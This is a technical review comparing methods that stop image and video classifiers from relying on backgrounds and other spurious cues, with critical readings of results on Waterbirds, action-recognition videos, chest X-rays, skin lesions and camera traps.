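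The confusion loss, used in both this study and Kim and colleagues', raised accuracy by about 10 points on the reversed pets but lowered it by almost 5 on CIFAR-10S. One likely reason is that the reversed pets left more room for improvement. Ordinary training got a quarter to a third of them wrong, so a method could damage the features somewhat and still raise accuracy overall. On the colour images of CIFAR-10S, a network that ignored colour would gain only about four points. The finer concept labels probably helped with the pets too.

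The same correlation does far more harm when training images are scarce. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri, 2021) kept only 5% of the images in CIFAR-10S, which left 250 per class, including about a dozen exceptions to the correlation. On colour images, ordinary training reached 41.0% accuracy and training on greyscale versions of the same images reached 65.6%, so the gap grew from 4 points to almost 25. Separate predictions reached 59.3%. Mazumder and colleagues raised this to 66.4% by adding two techniques that don't target colour: they also trained the network to give similar features to two altered copies of an image and to imitate an earlier trained copy of itself. The extra harm from scarce data matters for small experiments like the one on jaguars and whales, which used about 5,000 photographs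 to train its network to recognise the animals.

### Which layer to act on

Wang and colleagues placed their adversaries at or near the end of the network. Klochkov and colleagues found that the position can matter a great deal in their experiments on striped digits, where they penalised the weights of a linear concept classifier. They also normalised each layer's outputs, because the network could otherwise shrink those weights just by rescaling its features.

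With only one penalty, the network that finished at 84% had reached 96% early in training and then got worse. Adding a second penalty at its widest layer raised its final accuracy. Its last convolutional layer reduced about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, whereas in the two networks that needed only one penalty, the last layer was just 1.6 and 1.8 times narrower than the one before. Of the combinations that Klochkov and colleagues tried on the first network, penalising the second and last of its four layers gave the most stable training.

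A small example shows why squeezing could matter. Suppose a wide layer has one number *o* for the shape of the digit and another number *b* for the stripes, and the next layer has room for only their sum,

$$z = o + b.$$

A penalty on *b* in the wide layer can remove the stripes without affecting the shape. Once the stripes and shape have been added together in *z*, anything that shrinks *z* also shrinks the evidence about the digit. The gradient reaches the earlier layer and could train it to pass on only *o*, but reducing *z* to zero also satisfies the penalty.

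Acting only on an early layer can also fail, because the penalty covers only linear classifiers and later layers can combine features that don't individually reveal the stripes into one that does. Klochkov and colleagues therefore recommend acting on most of the layers just before a narrowing, including the one before the output.

They tested the rule on a 14-layer residual network with six such layers, applying the penalty to many sets of layers. (The published table appears to have its training and test columns swapped, so the figures here reverse them.) The five best sets reported each included at least four of the six layers and gave 86 to 96% accuracy on plain digits. The five worst each included at most one and gave 20 to 47%, although the networks classified the striped training digits perfectly. For this network, the choice of layers mattered more than whether an adversary was used.

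The rule comes from tests on small networks with simple stripes, and the concept examples in the first of these tests included plain digits. Still, it is a reason to try attaching branches at several depths when a DANN fails. But in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' experiments on gender leakage, a branch at the last block worked better than one at the block before, so the best position probably varies.

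### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and other datasets

Klochkov and colleagues then moved to datasets in which a few training images break the correlation, and measured accuracy in the worst group. They compared their method with two others. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains a second one that gives extra weight to the images the first got wrong. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs to know the group of every training image. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

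| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair, despite gender | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.0 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 91.1 |
| Concept removal at several layers | 68.2 | 83.9 | 57.4 | 96.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |

For the coloured digits, the task was to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that recognised every digit would match only 75% of the labels, while colour matched 90%. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and failed almost completely where it indicated the wrong label. Concept removal improved accuracy greatly, but its results were very unreliable, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points between runs.

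On Waterbirds, applying the method to several layers did not prevent a large loss of accuracy. Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets where the protected concept is a photographic background, and the only one where the method did worse than ordinary training. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features are harder to remove, which at least fits the difference in results between striped and coloured digits.

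They also removed every blond man from the training images of celebrities and then tested the networks on blond men. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 76.8% after ordinary training and 80.3% after concept removal; with a smaller ResNet-18, the figures were 73.3% and 81.1%. Because there were only five runs, and single runs varied by up to 8.5 points, this is only moderate evidence that removal helps with a combination missing from the training images. The researchers also chose the settings using validation images that included blond men.

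### Swapping the backgrounds

A developer who can separate the object from its background can change the training images instead of removing information from the features. Roder and Schweighofer's Automated Background Swapping does this so that the background no longer predicts the label. A small detector network learns which parts of an image show the object. For Waterbirds, someone marked the bird in 287 images on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which took a little over four hours. The detector then separates all 4,795 training images into birds and backgrounds, and a generative model fills the holes where the birds were. Finally, the software turns, shifts and resizes each bird, pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, and trains a classifier on the result.

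Choosing a random background doesn't require background labels. The software picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. Since most landbirds stand on land and most waterbirds on water, each bird appears on each type of background about half the time.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, first with the usual 240 training images that break the correlation and then without them. All the methods used a ResNet-50:

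| Training | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 22.0 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Altered images made with exact outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Background swapping hardly needs training images that break the usual pairing of object and background, because it creates such images itself. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, it scored 90.8% with these exceptions in the training data and 89.8% without them, while the method that uses exact outlines fell to 45.5% without them.

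Roder and Schweighofer describe DANNs among the earlier approaches but did not test one. The closest method in their comparison is CORAL, which is also meant to make features similar across backgrounds, but matches their variances and correlations instead of using an adversary. It helped a little when the training images included some landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Without those exceptions, every land image shows a landbird and every water image a waterbird, so making the backgrounds look alike also makes the birds look alike. A DANN with land and water as its concept labels would have the same problem. The gains in the experiment on pets with one brightness per species show that failure isn't certain, but the concept labels in that experiment varied within each class.

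Waterbirds may overstate how well background swapping works. Its test images are also birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so the method trains on almost exactly the kind of image that appears in the test. Roder and Schweighofer also chose their settings for the version with exceptions, using worst-group accuracy on validation images. They then reused those settings for the version without exceptions, which a developer who had no exceptions could not do.

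Their two other datasets avoid the first problem because image generators produced each scene as a whole. One shows four dog breeds in six settings. In its hardest version without exceptions, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, and the method with exact outlines did slightly better at 66.7%. In the easiest version with exceptions, it did not improve (89.1% before and 88.9% after). The other dataset shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four environments, with no exceptions in training. Worst-group accuracy there was 9.5% with ordinary training, 4.7% with CORAL and 87.2% with background swapping.

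The detector matters more than the quality of the new backgrounds. Filling the holes with the average colour of the remaining background, instead of using a generative model, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points. Labelling too many patches as bird, including some background, also did little harm. Labelling too few was much worse, presumably because pieces of the original bird then stayed in its background and were misleading when another bird was pasted on top.

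The method can only remove context that occupies a different part of the image from the object. It would not stop a network from using the brightness of a cat's fur, or a colour cast over a whole photograph.

### Generating counterexamples

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier's own mistakes to retrain it. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.) The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses a generative model to edit an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then compares the two images to determine whether the object itself has changed. The method adds the edited image to the training set with the correct label and retrains the classifier, and it can repeat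 this cycle several times.

Suppose the edit replaces the sea behind a killer whale with forest, and the classifier now predicts "jaguar". The teacher still labels the animal a whale, so the training set gains an image of a whale in a forest, which it lacked. Nobody has to identify the background as a problem beforehand. If the edit instead turns the whale itself into a jaguar, the classifier was using the right evidence.

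Bender and colleagues tested this on five datasets with an average over the four combinations of label and unwanted cue. A network that follows only the cue gets two combinations right and two wrong, so it scores 50%. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images each and a correlation of 0.96 on a scale where 1 leaves no exceptions:

| Training | Squares, background brightness | Smiles, copyright tag | Blond hair, gender | Tumour tissue, hospital | Follicles, size |
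|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Only the first column tests backgrounds, and the test is very simple. The network had to judge the brightness of a small square placed at random on a much larger background, which usually matched the square's brightness. With ordinary training, the network relied almost entirely on the background.

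The task in the last column is closer to practical use. The network must tell resting follicles from growing ones in images of rat ovarian follicles, based on their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a network can do well using size alone. Swapping backgrounds would not help, because size is a property of the follicle itself.

None of the compared methods is adversarial. The closest is RR-ClArC, which finds a direction in the features that represents the unwanted cue and penalises the network for being sensitive to it. RR-ClArC used perfect labels for the cue, which counterfactual knowledge distillation did not need.

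On the squares, Bender and colleagues report that their method still worked when no training image broke the correlation. They say no existing method can handle this case, but background swapping and the older method with exact outlines both did on Waterbirds. Their own result also depends on outside knowledge, which in most of the experiments came from a teacher network trained on additional data without the correlation. A developer with that data could train the classifier on it directly.

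Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, the more realistic case, on the squares. With a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round of corrections, accuracy improved clearly, though less than with the network as teacher. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gain came from the teacher's judgments and not just from the extra images. The choice of image editor matters just as much. With the squares at a correlation of 0.96, two other editors left accuracy unchanged at 51.1%, because a teacher cannot correct anything unless the edits change the background.

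## Results on new datasets, hospitals and cameras

Most of the tests so far used images that researchers had edited, or sorted to break a known correlation. In practice, people usually move a classifier to a new hospital, camera or video collection, where many things change at once and nobody has listed the changes. If reliance on context is a major reason classifiers fail in new places, removing it should help there too.

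### Human actions in video

A network trained to recognise human actions is likely to rely on the scene, because people mostly play basketball on basketball courts. Choi and colleagues trained a network on about 76,000 YouTube videos of 200 actions, with a gradient reversal branch that was trained to predict the type of scene, using labels predicted by an existing scene classifier. A scene branch matched those labels 29.7% of the time after ordinary training and 2.9% after scene removal, which is still almost ten times the 0.3% expected from random guessing. The figures also appear to come from the branch used in training, so they may understate how much scene information remains.

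They then discarded the branch and continued training the network on three other video datasets. HMDB-51 and UCF-101 cover 51 and 101 human actions. Diving48 covers 48 kinds of dive, all filmed in similar surroundings. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary first stage | Scene removed in first stage | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 5.8% |
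| UCF-101 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| Diving48 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 13.9% |

Scene removal also helped a little with two related tasks. Average precision rose from 36.7 to 38.2 for finding when an action starts and ends in a long video, and from 32.5 to 34.5 for locating the person performing an action. The videos for the second task are a subset of HMDB-51, so that result adds little independent evidence.

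The second stage of training used only the ordinary label loss and updated the whole extractor, so the network could learn about scenes again. The experiment therefore shows that scene removal gave the network a better starting point, but not that the finished classifier ignores scenes. Relearning scenes might also explain why accuracy rose even on UCF-101, where scenes are very informative and a network that ignored them should be at a disadvantage.

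Choi and colleagues measured how informative the scenes in a dataset are with

$$B = \log\frac{M_{\text{scene}}}{M_{\text{guess}}},$$

where *M*_scene is the accuracy of predicting the action from the features of a scene classifier and *M*_guess is the accuracy of guessing. On UCF-101 these are 59.7% and 1.0%, so *B* is 4.09. On Diving48, *B* is only 1.26, which means that scene features are about 3.5 times as accurate as guessing. The relative gain from scene removal was larger where *B* was smaller, with a correlation of −0.896.

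One would expect this pattern if the method works by reducing reliance on scenes, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The seven data points come from only three datasets, with three standard splits of HMDB-51, three of UCF-101 and one of Diving48. Measuring relative gain also favours Diving48, because its baseline was just 18%. HMDB-51 gained the most in percentage points.

Scene removal was also only one of two changes to the training. Choi and colleagues ran a person detector on the videos, painted over everyone it found, and trained the network to give all actions equal probability when nobody was visible. This second loss needs no adversary. They separated the two on HMDB-51:

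| Losses added in the first stage | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Painted-over people | 55.0 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Adversarial scene branch | 56.4 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Both | 56.4 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

The adversarial branch alone accounts for most of the improvement, although it added only half a point on the second split. There is no such breakdown for UCF-101 and Diving48, so the gains there can't be credited to the branch in particular.

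A later comparison casts doubt on whether these gains came from relying less on the background. *ALBAR* reports results for Choi and colleagues' method on a newer network, tested on the original videos and on versions with the background behind the people replaced. On HMDB-51, the method scored slightly higher than ordinary training on the original videos (74.7% compared with 73.9%) but lower on replaced backgrounds (40.0% compared with 43.9%). On UCF-101, it scored lower than ordinary training on all three kinds of replacement background. This may not be a fair test of the method, because the newer network had already been pretrained on a large video collection in the ordinary way, whereas Choi and colleagues removed scene information during pretraining. Still, the results show that a method can improve a network's accuracy on ordinary videos while making it less accurate when the background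 changes.

### What the adversarial part contributes

*ALBAR* needs no scene labels. It repeats one frame from a video to make a clip with no motion, then reverses the gradient of the action-classification loss on that clip. This penalises the network for recognising the action from a still picture. An entropy loss pushes the network's predictions on still clips towards equal probabilities, and a gradient penalty keeps training stable.

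The table shows what each part does on HMDB-51, in per cent. "Still clips" are single frames from the videos with replaced backgrounds, so accuracy on them should be low. The last column counts a video only if the network is right about the moving version and wrong about the still one:

| Added losses | Original videos | Replaced backgrounds | Still clips | Right on moving, wrong on still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
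| None | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Reversed label loss | 72.6 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Entropy | 71.6 | 46.0 | 3.0 | 44.3 |
| Reversed label loss and entropy | 72.2 | 46.8 | 0.5 | 46.7 |
| Entropy and gradient penalty | 73.9 | 49.1 | 9.7 | 41.1 |
| All three | 72.8 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 53.2 |

With the reversed loss alone, the network never classified a still clip correctly. Random guessing among 51 actions would be right about 2% of the time, so the network must still have recognised many of the actions and output a different label. Raff and Sylvester called this failure "throwing the game". On replaced backgrounds, the network did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

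The reversed loss was useful only in combination with other terms. Adding it to the entropy loss raised accuracy on replaced backgrounds by 0.8 points, and adding it to both the entropy loss and the gradient penalty raised that accuracy by 4.4 points. It also needed careful tuning, since doubling its weight lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 44.5% on replaced backgrounds and from 73.2% to 67.8% on the original videos.

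The last column, *ALBAR*'s headline measure, exaggerates the benefit. It rose by 14.5 points with the reversed loss alone, even though that network recognised fewer actions on replaced backgrounds. This happened because the score rises when a network fails on still clips, and the reversed loss trains the network to fail on them. The gain of 9.6 points on replaced backgrounds is a better guide to the full method's benefit.

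Even that kind of test can include some of the original scenery, as an earlier version for UCF-101 did because it cut people out with rectangular boxes. *ALBAR* replaced the boxes with tight outlines, and the accuracy of ordinary training fell from an average of 42.3% to 18.8%. StillMix, which mixes still frames from other videos into the training clips, went from about ten points ahead of *ALBAR* to 1.6 points behind. Tighter outlines may also have cut away useful objects, but leftover scenery probably explains much of the difference.

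The best evidence on unedited videos comes from 1,038 clips of actions in unusual places. Accuracy on these clips was 57.6% with ordinary training, 59.8% with *ALBAR* (about 23 more clips than ordinary training), and 59.2% with StillMix, which has no adversary. On typical videos of the same actions, *ALBAR* was half a point less accurate than ordinary training. Features from an *ALBAR* network also raised another system's AUROC for detecting unusual events in surveillance footage from 0.824 to 0.849. For finding actions in long videos, they raised average precision only from 54.9 to 55.2.

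These gains may come entirely from ignoring cues other than the background, because *ALBAR* also penalises the use of other things visible in a still frame, such as the person's clothes and whatever they are holding. *ALBAR* acknowledges that it assumes no still information is useful, a strong assumption for an action such as playing the violin.

A small experiment on Waterbirds applied the same idea to images. Training used each photograph and a copy of its background without the bird, and penalised the network for predicting the bird's class from the background alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.5% with no tuning. As with Jia and colleagues' empty scenes, the penalty on bare backgrounds doesn't discourage the network from recognising the animal. However, the method needs a matching background for every training image.

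Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, trained two networks side by side. The first could learn only from still information, because it either processed each frame separately or received shuffled or identical frames. A loss pushed the second network's features to be statistically independent of the first's. They also kept the scene branch and the gradient reversal layer. The branch was trained to predict the scene from the second network's features.

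To measure reliance on the background, they placed people in front of backgrounds from videos of a different action. The table gives accuracy on these videos and, in brackets, the share of mistakes in which the network named the background's action. Both are in per cent, and the last two columns are averages over the versions they tested:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Two networks | Two networks and scene branch |
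|---|---|---|---|
| 32 actions where motion matters | 9.6 (36.3) | 16.1 (32.2) | 14.8 (29.7) |
| UCF-101 | 19.6 (32.7) | 25.2 (25.2) | 25.2 (26.9) |
| 13 UCF actions where motion matters | 23.6 (31.2) | 34.1 (24.5) | 30.9 (25.4) |
| 13 UCF actions recognisable without motion | 11.7 (37.8) | 14.3 (28.8) | 13.7 (32.4) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the pair of networks. Adding the scene branch lowered accuracy on swapped backgrounds in 13 of 16 comparisons, and it consistently made mistakes less likely to follow the background only on the first dataset. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless say in their summary that the experiments confirm the importance of the scene branch, though they are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that its effect depends heavily on the dataset and settings. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so some of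 the smaller differences may be noise. But if the other network has already removed most of the static information, a scene branch may have little left to remove, and its reversed gradient can still damage features that the classifier needs.

### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Medical images are a harder test because a model trained at one hospital often does worse at another. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) suspected that the direction of the X-rays was one cause. The rays enter through the chest in an anterior-posterior image and through the back in a posterior-anterior image. Staff usually take anterior-posterior images with a portable scanner, often because the patient is too ill to move.

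The direction of the X-ray beam affects the apparent size of organs, and portable scanners may print a word such as "PORTABLE" on the image. A network can therefore detect the direction and use it as a clue to how ill the patient is. The clue's reliability depends on the hospital. Pneumonia is usually more common in images from portable scanners, but in the Stanford training data it was less common in them, at 2.1% of anterior-posterior images compared with 3.9% of posterior-anterior ones.

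The adversary in this study saw only the network's pneumonia score, so the method is not a DANN in the strict sense. Training alternated between a full pass through the data for the adversary and a single batch for the classifier, which kept the adversary close to its best. This removes the view from the output and leaves the features free to contain it. Janizek and colleagues tested the result on images from Stanford and on a collection released by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had played no part in training. The table gives AUROC for pneumonia, averaged over three training runs:

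| Training | Stanford images | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary for the view | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View added as an input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Images discarded to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Images resampled to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary lowered performance on the Stanford images and raised it on the new ones, as one would expect if the network had stopped using a shortcut that worked only at Stanford. The performance gap between the two collections fell from 0.088 to 0.008, but more than half of that change came from the loss at Stanford, so the smaller gap alone would overstate the method's benefit. The Stanford test set contained only 100 images with pneumonia, which makes the loss there hard to measure precisely.

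The last two rows don't fit this explanation well. Both methods also break the link between view and pneumonia in the training data, so they should have helped for the same reason. One equalised the rates by discarding 35% of the training images, which may explain its poor result, but resampling discarded none and did even worse. Both methods also did poorly on the Stanford images, and their results varied a lot between runs, so the training itself may have gone badly.

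After adversarial training, the last layer's features still separated the two views, along a direction almost perpendicular to the one that separated healthy from diseased lungs. This network is not agnostic by Jia and colleagues' first definition, because its features reveal the view. But the adversary could no longer predict the view from the pneumonia score, which is closer to their second definition, that a network never uses the concept in a decision.

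The study also gives a clear example of a concept that a network can detect but doesn't use. A network trained to identify a patient's sex from an X-ray did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9997. But the ordinary pneumonia score did not predict sex, presumably because pneumonia was almost equally common in men and women. Heat maps were less helpful, because pixels all over the image, including inside the lungs, helped to identify the X-ray view. Janizek and colleagues therefore could not tell from a map whether the pneumonia network relied on the view.

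### Rulers and ink on skin images

Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a mole or mark it with ink before photographing it, and a classifier for skin cancer can learn to respond to the ruler or ink. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, 2020) had reason to think from earlier work that such networks relied on something other than the lesion. A network trained on images in which a black box hid the lesion and at least 70% of the picture had still reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on complete images.

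They labelled 2,594 training images by hand for seven possible cues: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None was strongly correlated with cancer. They suggest that a network may combine many weak cues, but think it more likely that it relies on differences in equipment too subtle for people to see. An adversary would not help with those differences, because nobody could label them.

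They then applied Kim and colleagues' method with one branch for each cue. To make the problem visible, they built a "trap set", in which the cues pointed one way in the training images and the opposite way in the test images. They also tested on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. It contains both close-ups taken through a skin microscope and ordinary photographs. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18:

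| Training | Trap test | Atlas close-ups | Atlas photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Skin around the lesion replaced by an average image | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that current methods are not ready to solve the problem. The trap test supports this conclusion, since adversarial training only raised the network's performance to the level of guessing, and replacing the surrounding skin worked better. The atlas results are more encouraging. Performance rose on both kinds of image, and nobody had edited those images or reversed their correlations.

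They single out the improvement on ordinary photographs as the largest, but that relies on comparing different networks. A ResNet-152 with the adversary scored 0.701, while an Inception-v4 without it scored 0.634. When both use ResNet-18, the gain on photographs is 0.024, smaller than the 0.038 gain on close-ups.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reached a more favourable conclusion than Bissoto and colleagues. They argue that Bissoto and colleagues' seven branches may have interfered with one another when used together, and that the earlier study never tested the branches separately or tried another method. They therefore removed one cue at a time and compared Kim and colleagues' method, the confusion loss, and a combination of the two.

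For ink, they made the training data more biased by removing images of inked harmless lesions and duplicating images of inked cancerous ones. Their test set had two images of each of 130 lesions, one with ink and one without, and 23 of the lesions were cancerous. This is a much better test than a new collection because only the ink differs between the two images of a lesion. For rulers, they added rulers to the unmarked images. They conclude that these methods can reasonably reduce both biases, and that different methods work best for different cues.

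The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed. Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove seven cues together and tested on images where all seven pointed to the wrong class. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove one known cue, which they had strengthened themselves. They attached their branches after a complete pre-trained extractor, while Bissoto and colleagues attached theirs after the second of four blocks, so the later blocks could still combine the remaining traces of a cue. However, Bissoto and colleagues also tried a later position in the larger network, and deeper branches, and neither improved the results.

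### Why a gain does not identify its cause

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also removed information about the type of imaging instrument from their networks' features, and report that this improved performance on new collections, including the same atlas and 852 photographs from the Asan dataset. But most of the patients in the training images were white and Western, while the atlas and Asan images represent a wider range of ethnic groups. The cameras, the patients and the mixture of diseases all changed together, so the improvement could have several causes.

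*Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) removed skin tone information from a melanoma classifier, using labels from an algorithm that the paper describes as having low accuracy. With the confusion loss, performance on the atlas photographs rose by 14.8%. The paper says the origin of these photographs is unknown, but that they appear to include more people with darker skin, so the gain "could be interpreted as evidence" of reduced skin-tone bias.

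Bissoto and colleagues had also improved performance on atlas photographs by removing rulers, ink and hair. Together, these results raise the possibility that adversarial training helps on this collection for a more general reason, such as preventing overfitting, although each result alone seems to support a particular explanation. Another possibility is that each cue does a little harm, so removing any of them helps.

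A related difficulty is that a protected concept usually consists of several features. An adversary for the X-ray view penalises everything that helps to identify the view, including the printed word, the apparent size of the heart and any blur from portable equipment. If the new hospital doesn't print words on its images, removing the view would improve performance there because the network had stopped using the word, even if the direction of the rays made no difference. Conversely, removing a harmful cue may produce no gain if the same training destroys useful features, or if the cue also works in the new hospital.

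Janizek and colleagues did more than the skin studies to narrow down the cause. They repeated the training with the patient's age as the concept to remove, which they did not expect to be a misleading cue that changed between hospitals. AUROC on the new collection was then 0.695, slightly below the 0.703 of ordinary training. This suggests that the benefit depends on which concept is removed and does not come from adversarial training in general. The jaguar and killer whale experiment lacked this kind of control.

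They also changed the strength of the correlation directly. Each of four training sets had 20,000 Stanford images, half from each view, and the same overall rate of pneumonia. Only the way the pneumonia cases were divided between the views differed:

| Pneumonia cases, one view to the other | AUROC on new collection | AUROC for reading the view from the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.496 |
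| 2 to 1 | 0.624 | 0.756 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.575 | 0.944 |

As the correlation grew stronger, the network's score became a better predictor of the view, and the network did worse on the new collection. At a ratio of 2 to 1, the correct diagnosis alone predicted the view with an AUROC of about 0.52, while the network's score predicted it with an AUROC of 0.756. The network therefore used the view heavily even though the correlation was mild. These networks had no adversary, so the experiment is good evidence that the view can do harm, but only indirect evidence that removing information about the view caused the improvement from 0.703 to 0.739.

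The main gap in the evidence is that the new dataset had no view labels. With them, Janizek and colleagues could have checked whether pneumonia was more common in the opposite view there, and whether the adversary corrected the mistakes a view-based shortcut would produce. Healthy patients imaged in the view linked to pneumonia at Stanford should have received lower scores after the adversary removed view information. If the improvement had been just as large among images of a single view, something other than the shortcut would have to explain much of it.

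Using the hospital as the concept to remove would cover differences that nobody has identified, but it would bundle even more differences together. Information about the hospital is also difficult to remove completely, as Bouaziz and Chebouba found with their probe.

### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps are the closest practical case to the problem of separating jaguars from their backgrounds. A camera fixed to a tree photographs passing animals against the same bushes and rocks each time. A network can learn to associate a particular fallen log with deer, which doesn't help it classify pictures from another camera.

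In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested methods on real changes of hospital, region and camera. In the wildlife test, a network must name the species in photographs from cameras it has not seen. The data has 203,029 labelled photographs from 323 cameras, to which they added 819,120 unlabelled photographs from another 3,215 cameras. They compared DANN with other methods for making features alike, and with methods that learn from a network's own predictions or from unlabelled images.

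Many of the methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled images alone. No method, including DANN, clearly succeeded on the wildlife photographs. The only clear successes were in two other tasks, finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital and classifying land use in satellite images. Both relied heavily on data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

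Part of the difficulty may be that cameras differ in which animals they photograph as well as in their backgrounds. Making the features independent of the background then limits accuracy, as with the whales at sea. This conflict between independence and accuracy is likely to be severe with hundreds of cameras and many rare species, because some species will appear at only a few cameras.

The extra photographs came from neither the training cameras nor the test cameras. In Ganin and colleagues' experiments with digits, the network had unlabelled examples of the very images it would be tested on. Here, it could learn to represent photographs from the labelled and extra cameras similarly, but the test cameras could still show unfamiliar scenery. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier evaluations focused on digits, sketches and computer-generated images, and that methods that succeed with one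 kind of change may not succeed with another.

Camera traps often fire when no animal is in view, and the resulting pictures show the same background that appears behind the animals at other times. None of these methods was designed to use such empty frames. A concept branch trained on them would avoid the poor match between Jia and colleagues' forest paths and the jaguars' surroundings.
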